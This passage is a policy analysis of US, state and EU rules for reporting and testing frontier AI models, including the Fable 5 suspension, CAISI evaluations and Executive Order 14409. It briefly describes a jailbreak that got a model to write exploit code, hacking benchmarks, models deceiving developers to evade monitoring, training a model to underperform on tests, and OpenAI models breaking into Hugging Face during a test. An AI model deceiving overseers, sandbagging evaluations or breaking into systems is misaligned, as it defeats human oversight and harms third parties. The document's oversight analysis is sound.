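The requirement that the information serve the administration of the act was harder to meet. BIS argued in the Federal Register that military manufacturers were already putting AI into aircraft, satellites and security software, so the government needed to know which models were reliable and secure enough for those uses. That is a good reason to ask about reliability tests and the protection of weights. The connection between a study of defense suppliers and whether a model can help a terrorist make a pathogen is less obvious. BIS answered that such results would show whether the defense industry needed investment to counter the danger. That is plausible, but it sounds as if BIS wanted the results for safety regulation and was looking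 for a defense reason to request them. A court might have accepted the argument, because section 705 leaves the president so much discretion. No court had to decide, since the companies best placed to sue had shown no interest in doing so.

Broader criticism of the act has continued since the order was repealed. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that administrations of both parties have turned the act into a general tool of economic intervention. But he is mainly concerned with subsidies for favored industries, and requiring companies to answer questions is a milder use of the act.

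### Did agencies get to see the reports?

The order led to both developers' reports to Commerce and M-24-10, OMB's 2024 memorandum on agencies' use of AI. Connecting the two would have made sense, because an agency considering a model could then have asked Commerce what the developer had reported, instead of negotiating for the results with a vendor that might never have seen them.

OMB's memo M-24-10 gave agencies no right to see what Commerce received and no procedure for asking. In it, Young, then OMB's director, told agencies that couldn't get the data behind a model to obtain a sufficient description from the vendor. She also encouraged agencies to write contracts for generative AI that require the results of internal or external tests, including red-teaming, "particularly for dual-use foundation models". Developers of those models had to report to Commerce, so OMB was advising agencies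 to negotiate for test results that Commerce could demand.

The two parts therefore ran in parallel, with shared definitions but a somewhat different focus. Young listed discriminatory, misleading, inflammatory, unsafe or deceptive outputs as examples of what red-teaming should look for, while the interim reports to Commerce concentrated on weapons, hacking and self-replication. A disability agency would have found little in those reports about missed diagnoses. It might have learned more under the draft rule, because BIS could have asked developers how well their models resist hidden instructions.

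Confidentiality would have been another obstacle. Section 705 prohibits publishing or disclosing survey answers unless the president finds that withholding them is contrary to the national defense. It isn't clear that this would have stopped Commerce from showing a report to another agency. The order required companies to inform "the Federal Government", not just Commerce, and BIS has carried out surveys at the request of the Defense Department, Homeland Security and NASA. But those agencies wanted studies of defense industries, and a benefits office choosing software to summarize claims would have had a weaker case for access. Commerce would also have worried that companies would be less candid if their answers circulated widely.

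### What the repeal ended and what it left

President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office with *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which canceled dozens of Biden's orders and memoranda. He also directed two White House officials to review everything the government had done under those orders and memoranda, and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. The reporting rule was still a proposal, so the quarterly reporting requirement had never taken effect. The new order included no specific instruction about the survey answers that Commerce already held.

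The order's requirements for agencies survived its repeal better than those for developers, because OMB carried most of M-24-10's duties into M-25-21. The advice that agencies ask for red-team results was weakened, since OMB mentions red-teaming in M-26-04 only as a check for bias.

The 10^26 threshold also survived, because California and New York reused it in their own laws. At the federal level, Trump's order of June 2026 relies on voluntary testing, and Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) concludes that any regulation would have to come from Congress. That is probably right for licensing, but a duty to report is a lighter requirement, and Trump's revocation of Biden's order left in place the statute Biden had used. A president could try using section 705 of that statute to require the reports again.

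That depends on Congress renewing section 705. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four provisions of the act that never expire, and section 705, the power to collect information, isn't one of them. The rest of the act reached its expiry date in September 2025, and Congress didn't extend it until November. An update from the Congressional Research Service (2026) gave the next expiry date as 30 September 2026. According to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026), a stopgap law that funds the government until 11 December also extended programs for defense production. If that extension runs only as long as the funding, the power that Biden used to compel safety reports will lapse after 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it.

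## Reports that California, New York and EU law require

Since President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, no federal rule has made developers report their safety tests. California and the European Union now require this by law, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The disability agency can read some of the resulting documents without negotiating for access. Developers send the more detailed ones to regulators in confidence, and a federal agency has no right to see them.

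California's law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. AGORA, a database of AI laws, has the full text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the version she signed on 27 March 2026 closely follows California's law. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, also moved the start date to January 2027. In the EU, the AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, who can show that they comply by following a detailed, voluntary Code of Practice.

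| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; enforceable from 2 August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | All developers of general-purpose models on the EU market; more duties for models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
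| Public | Safety framework; a report on each new model | Same, plus a state list of large developers | Summary of training content; sometimes summaries of safety documents |
| Regulator only | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | Same, plus company contacts | Technical documentation on request; full safety framework and model reports; incident reports |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
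| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The two states use the threshold from Biden's order and explicitly count later training towards it, which Commerce's draft rule had left unclear. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* says that only a handful of models exceeded the threshold in mid-2026, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If the claims assistant runs on a smaller model, the agency may find no reports required by the states and have to rely only on the EU documents.

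The penalties differ far more than the thresholds. For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the EU maximum would be $600 million, while California's is $1 million per violation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York's maximums were ten times higher before the amendment. Both states' main penalties apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish a basic report on it, but SB 53 sets no civil penalty for failing to do so.

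### What developers publish under the state laws

A large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what protections it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it manages risks from using its own models internally. The company must also follow the framework it publishes, and the state can penalize it if it doesn't.

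But each company writes its own promises, and neither state specifies which tests to run or what result should stop a release, so a developer with a vague framework could easily comply. Of the two, only New York asks for a description "in detail". A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The second public document is a transparency report, which the developer must publish by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. All frontier developers must state basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can put all this in a system card.

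Both laws define catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A developer can therefore publish a complete transparency report without mentioning missed diagnoses or instructions hidden in a claimant's letter. Similarly, the ban on materially false statements covers what a developer says about catastrophic risk and about following its framework, but not what it says about accuracy on scanned files.

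Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. If the developer of the claims assistant's model discloses that it removed details of a safeguard test for security reasons, the agency knows that the test exists and can ask to read the passage under a confidentiality agreement. The agency should ask the developer rather than the state, because neither law requires the developer to file the unredacted version.

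### What goes only to the states

Large developers must send California and New York a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The summaries go to California's Office of Emergency Services and to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. Both states exempt these summaries and the incident reports from their public records laws.

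Federal agencies may still receive some of these reports. California's attorney general or emergency office may pass incident reports and employees' reports to the federal government, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. That provision doesn't mention the internal-use summaries. New York's office may share both the summaries and the incident reports with "other governmental entities". The disability agency could ask either state for what it may share, but the state could refuse.

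The incident reports may also be rare, because the states define a "critical safety incident" narrowly. It means one of four things:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

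During a test in July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No deaths or injuries are publicly known, so the break-in would probably have been reportable only if it met the fourth definition. A leak of claimants' medical records wouldn't be reportable.

If a developer discovers a qualifying incident on 1 March, it should report it to New York by 4 March but could wait until 16 March to tell California. New York's deadline runs from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, while California's runs from when the developer "discovers" it. SB 53 doesn't define that word, as Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out. Neither state requires the developer to tell its customers, so an agency still needs notice terms in its contract.

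Two smaller provisions could help a federal agency. SB 53 protects a developer's risk staff from retaliation if they tell a federal authority that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, or that the company has broken the law. New York requires each large developer to name a contact for government inquiries about its duties under the act. The state won't publish the contacts, so an agency would have to ask New York's office for the name.

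### What the EU requires

The EU has two levels of duties. The first applies to every developer of a general-purpose model, who must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Code of Practice has a standard form for the documentation, with entries such as the model's architecture, license, training process, data sources and energy use. Some entries are for companies that build on the model, and regulators can request the rest.

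Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including by simulated attack, and must reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the risks, which include weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. A disability agency may care more about threats to rights than about most of the risks that California and New York law cover.

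Under the Code, these developers send the European Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. The model report describes the model, the risks the developer identified, the test results and safeguards, and why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. It is probably the most useful document any of these laws requires, but the developer must publish a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

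Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta didn't sign. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements, but they can show that they comply in another way.

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents and information from developers and evaluate models itself, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also order changes, and the Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market, as Stan noted in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Later amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but not these powers.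 The high-risk rules were delayed to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. The first covered safety, security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission hasn't named its recipients, but they reportedly include developers of some of the most advanced models. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content.

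### Getting at the EU documents from Washington

The public training summary that EU law requires is the easiest to use, and it can help the disability agency complete the training-data part of its impact assessment. It is better evidence than a sales brochure, but it is meant mainly to help copyright holders and others see whether a developer used their material, so it doesn't show how well the model handles medical records.

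The confidential documents are harder to get. The AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it, but a benefits agency buying software doesn't regulate models. The agency may do better to go through its vendor. If the small firm that sells the claims assistant also sells a product in Europe that uses the same model, the developer must give the firm information about the model's capabilities and limitations. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes how such firms can complain to the Commission if they don't get this information.

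The agency should therefore ask each bidder whether it has received this documentation and may share it. The developer might have to agree to the sharing, since some of the material may be confidential. The vendor is entitled to much less than the full model report, so the agency would still have to negotiate for red-team results.

### What the first year has produced

Very little is public about the confidential filings. In early 2026, California had no official reporting system, only contact details on the emergency office's website. From January 2027, the office must produce yearly anonymized and aggregated reports on the incidents it has reviewed. New York's first report is due a year later. An agency won't be able to tell from these reports whether its own vendor's model was involved in an incident.

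OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, on the day that the Illinois House passed a bill similar to California's and New York's laws. OpenAI designed the framework to match the requirements of all three states. Buyers can compare a single framework with a competitor's more easily than three separate ones. Some EU training summaries are missing, which suggests that compliance is less consistent among less prominent developers.

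The main complaint about SB 53 is that nobody routinely checks what developers write. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This is largely right. A developer has to disclose how far it used outside evaluators, but the law doesn't require it to use any. Earlier drafts of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act required outside evaluation, but lawmakers removed the requirement from each, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of these laws by the think tank CSIS.

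The American Enterprise Institute, which generally favors lighter regulation, defends the approach. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason to keep specific tests out of a statute, but it doesn't justify having nobody check whether a company ran the tests it described.

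Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, support SB 53 but want California to strengthen outside assessment and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They also treat basic questions as open, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed a framework should be. (One contributor has since joined California's emergency office, and others have joined Anthropic and OpenAI.)

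The EU has stronger powers, but it can also learn of incidents late. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The AI Office had no enforcement powers at the time, so its response to the next such incident will be a fairer test.

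Illinois has gone furthest in requiring outside checks. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year. The audits start in January 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Developers will publish redacted summaries and send the full reports to the state. Agencies will then be able to read whether an auditor found that a developer followed its own framework, but not whether the framework was adequate.

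California followed in September with two laws on auditing. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, SB 813 sets up a framework for independent audits, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. An agency that receives an audit report could look up the auditor in the registry.

### Whether federal law will override the states

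President Trump's administration has tried to limit state AI laws since 2025. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on them that year but dropped it. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that Hochul still signed the RAISE Act soon afterwards.

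An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. Federal law overrides, or *preempts*, state law when Congress says so or when the two conflict, and courts settle disputes over preemption. The order therefore set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws as "unconstitutional, preempted, or otherwise unlawful", according to Edwards's *White House AI Action Plan* (2026). It also outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws.

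As of early December 2026, there is no public report that the task force has sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act. A preemption claim would be difficult because Congress has passed no disclosure statute that either law could conflict with. The government might do better to argue that the laws burden interstate commerce or compel companies to speak, but courts often uphold requirements to disclose facts about a product.

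Congress could settle the matter. In March 2026, the White House recommended a light national framework that would preempt existing and future state AI laws. The main bill now is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), by Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had objected to Biden's use of the Defense Production Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill to preempt only state laws that are less strict. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

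That change would make a large difference to agencies. If Congress sets a minimum, states can keep stricter rules, such as Illinois's audits. If it sets a maximum, developers could stop publishing anything that federal law doesn't require. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, which makes a minimum more likely. But they will have 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, and Trump could veto the bill. The bill would probably need Republican support, so Obernolte's position matters.

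An agency can also weaken state reporting by accident. SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If the disability agency bought directly from the developer and barred it by contract from discussing incidents with anyone else, the developer could argue that it doesn't have to report them to California. The agency should exempt legally required reports from its confidentiality terms.

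The agency should also save a copy of any framework or transparency report it relies on, because the developer may replace the document and Congress may remove the duty to publish it. To get the same information about later versions of the model, the agency can require it in the contract, and that requirement would apply even if SB 53 no longer did.

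## Government testing of models before release

California, New York and the EU rely mostly on developers' reports on their own tests. The federal government also tests models itself, usually with the developer's consent. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, does this under agreements with individual companies. Executive Order 14409 added a second voluntary route for models that are unusually good at hacking. In June 2026, Commerce's use of export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models, and critics have since questioned how voluntary the testing is.

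### CAISI's agreements with developers

The first two agreements date from August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding that gave the institute access to their major new models before and after public release. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

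Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026. Under the agreements, described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can test models before and after release, on classified systems if necessary. Developers frequently give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

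NIST mentions no penalty for a developer that withholds a model, and it describes the results as "voluntary product improvements". CAISI can't order a developer to change anything. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* points out that CAISI has no authority to restrict models, is underfunded, and has no confirmed director.

The center's independence is also in some doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An agency that relies on one of the center's findings now has more reason to ask who saw it before publication, though the request doesn't show that anyone has altered a test result.

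### What CAISI has published

Most of those 40 evaluations are not public. NIST's list of CAISI announcements, whose latest entry is an evaluation from April 2026, includes joint pre-deployment tests with the British institute from 2024 and later evaluations of Chinese models. The Chinese models usually have downloadable weights, so CAISI can test them without an agreement. Criticizing them also doesn't endanger CAISI's relations with the American companies whose cooperation it needs.

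In 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* concluded that the Chinese company's models were behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. That November, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but was behind the leading American models. In April 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier.

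The V4 Pro evaluation used nine benchmarks in five areas: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Digital Today reports that the model's combined score was about 200 points above that of the previous best Chinese model. On CAISI's scale, 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so 200 points multiply them by the square root of ten, or about 3.2. Digital Today describes the newer model as three times more likely to solve a task, but it is the odds that triple, not the probability. If the older model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and the newer model's are 3.2 to 1, so the newer model solves it about 76 per cent of the time.

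CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is more useful to a buyer because it also covers safeguards and security, where CAISI judged the model's performance "mixed". The model's overall abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the most detailed numbers on hacking. UK AISI and CAISI published it a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model. In one of their two tests, ExploitBench, a model receives 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and tries to turn each flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 never got as far as running its own code on the target, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

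The other test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models did so in six and seven. Because there were only ten attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

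The simulated network has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a planted route for the attacker. The institutes therefore concluded only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems once someone gives it initial access. They had switched off the American models' safeguards, so those scores are for versions that ordinary customers can't use. Kimi K3's safeguards were still on but didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

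### Executive Order 14409, step by step

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days from 2 June 2026 to set up a benchmark and a voluntary framework. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work. NIST, CAISI's parent body, has only a consulting role.

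The agencies first develop a classified process to measure how good AI models are at hacking, and set a threshold. The director of the NSA then decides which models are covered frontier models, after consulting CISA, the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, among others. Because the benchmark is classified, a developer can't work out for itself whether its model passes the threshold, as it could with the 10^26 threshold in Biden's order, but it can ask the government about a model that is still in development.

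If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which can be well before the public release. For example, if a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and power companies on 1 March and to everyone else on 1 April, the government's access could begin as early as 30 January. Because 30 days is a maximum, the government might also get only three days.

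Earlier drafts of the order allowed 90 days. Thirty days is probably enough to measure capabilities, since CAISI finished its GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after that model's release, but it leaves little time to fix a problem and test again. When Anthropic had to block a single known weakness in June, building the new safeguard and getting it through government review took more than two weeks.

The developer and the government also choose the trusted partners together. The purpose is to let operators of critical infrastructure find and repair their own weaknesses before attackers get a similar tool. The order doesn't specify who decides if the two disagree about a partner.

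Government access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. A restriction on *use* could matter as much as one on disclosure. For example, it might allow evaluators to measure a model's hacking ability but not to pass their findings to a procurement office. (Other laws also protect some of the information.)

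The order says that nothing in "this section" authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. This prevents agencies from citing the voluntary framework as a source of licensing power, but it doesn't ban licensing outright, and a later section preserves whatever authority agencies already have by law. Commerce used its existing authority over exports ten days after President Trump signed the order.

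### The unpublished framework

On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The official said the White House would discuss it with companies the next day. Wang (2026) noted in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the testing metrics and start date were also secret.

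More than two months later, the document was still unpublished. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists some questions outsiders couldn't answer, including which models the document covers, who may see it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could interfere with Britain's own testing.

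The public knows the framework's outline only from the order. Keeping the hacking benchmark secret makes sense, because a developer could train a model to underperform on a published test. That reason doesn't justify also keeping the number of days, the confidentiality terms and the procedure for disagreements secret.

### How Fable 5 went out of service

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was available to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive work.

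Before the launch, Anthropic worked with the US government, the British institute and private testers to try to break Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says this testing took thousands of hours in total. No tester found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behavior.

Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower technique, which they used to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report reached the government.

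At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forbidding it to give foreign nationals access to either model without a license, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

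Lutnick lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June, he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his finding that talks with the company had "yielded significant progress". He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, nineteen days after the shutdown. According to DW, Reuters saw a letter in which he listed what Anthropic had agreed to do in return. The Atlantic Council's summary says the company would look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity.

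Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier stops the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

### Did the jailbreak justify the shutdown?

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave nobody a new ability. It tested at least eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, and all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. The company stood to benefit from this result, but others could check it, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same argument in an open letter. If weaker models can do the same thing, taking Fable 5 offline reduces the danger very little.

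The best defence of the suspension rests on what officials could have known on 12 June. The demonstration showed what Amazon's researchers had obtained, but a determined attacker might have got more from the same technique. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* therefore defends a fast, sweeping suspension as the cautious choice, leaving the technical argument for later. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

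That could justify a suspension of a few days, but nineteen days is harder to defend without published evidence. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is the company's account of CAISI's opinion, and it includes no figures from CAISI. If it's accurate, though, the government's testers thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had prompted the order.

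Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, the Commerce bureau that controls exports, left this unresolved when he testified to a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said the letter was based on "our evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. When members asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he said this was CAISI's function. He also confirmed that there had been no interagency review, because a letter of this kind doesn't require one.

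### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell a single company, in confidence, that it needs a license for particular exports. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), he cited two powers. One is section 744.22, a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The other is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

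The regulation was an odd choice for an order that also applied to, for example, a Canadian engineer in San Francisco. Mayer Brown accepted that the risk from foreign intelligence services had some factual basis, but found no precedent for using these grounds to restrict every foreign person worldwide.

A more basic problem is whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Under the regulations, releasing technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. But Fable 5's users send it text and get text back, without seeing the weights or the code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote access to cloud software isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress is considering a bill that would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS doesn't already have that power.

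Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a possible reply from Commerce that access to a model might amount to handing over the technology, because a foreign company could send the model millions of questions and train its own on the answers, a method called distillation. The essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes laboriously reconstruct source code from a finished program, but the regulations don't treat giving a foreign national the program as this kind of export.

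The critics seem to have the better legal argument, but a court may never rule on it. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. The letter was effective until then because few companies would risk criminal penalties to test that argument in court.

### The "de facto licensing" argument

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* claims that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. The center, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration now sets the standards for powerful models, chooses who gets them early and decides when companies may release them. (Its author, Adam Conner, also wrote the October article on the framework's open questions.)

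Conner's main evidence besides Fable 5 is OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On 26 June, two weeks after the Commerce letter, OpenAI said it was limiting the launch to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

The administration's defense begins with the text of the order, which creates no duty to submit a model and expressly authorizes no license. OpenAI also described the limited launch as a short-term step while it helped to develop a repeatable process. The order, the Commerce letter and the GPT-5.6 launch differ in ways that matter for the argument:

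| | Executive Order 14409 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer need permission? | No | Yes, for access by foreign nationals | Not under any published rule |
| Penalty for going ahead | None | Criminal and civil | None announced |
| Criteria | Classified | Not given | Not given |
| How it ended | Still in force | Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days, on conditions | The government approved a broad launch after 12 days |

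Anthropic needed no permission to release Fable 5 on 9 June, so there was no general licensing system then. Three days later, Commerce imposed a formal license requirement on the model. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

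The strongest support for Conner's claim comes from the testimony of Kessler, who heads the export control agency, BIS. When a congressman asked what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that developers now know what to expect if they skip the order's pathway, because BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict who gets their models. A company that hears this from the head of BIS will reasonably treat participation as compulsory, whatever the order says.

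Still, Conner overstates how much is known. He infers from the timing that OpenAI agreed because of what had happened to Anthropic. That's plausible, but OpenAI may have had other reasons, including its own worries about misuse. Two companies' experience in a single summer also isn't enough to show that a system exists. A better test would be what happens when a developer releases a covered model without offering it to the government first. Because the framework is unpublished, outsiders might not recognize such a case.

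The arrangement is in one respect worse for developers than open licensing, because a company applying for an ordinary license knows the criteria and can usually challenge a refusal. The Atlantic Council wants Commerce to publish its criteria and to restrict a model only after a written finding from CAISI. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants it to do so through a transparent process set out in law.

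The shutdown could affect how much the government learns from testing. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if that information can lead to enforcement against them. So far, Anthropic, the one company that Commerce punished, has promised to share more. It has offered the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for the tests. But it made those promises on the day Commerce lifted the controls, and a developer that hasn't yet attracted attention may decide to share less.

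### Do the results reach agencies that buy AI?

If CAISI tested the model behind the disability agency's claims assistant before the model's release, the agency may never learn the results, because no published rule requires CAISI to share its findings with agencies that buy a model. The executive order lets the government share its benchmark assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", but doesn't mention agencies that buy models. The assessments come from a classified process, so a benefits office might have no one cleared to read them. The TRAINS Taskforce brings in experts from other agencies, but they work on national security.

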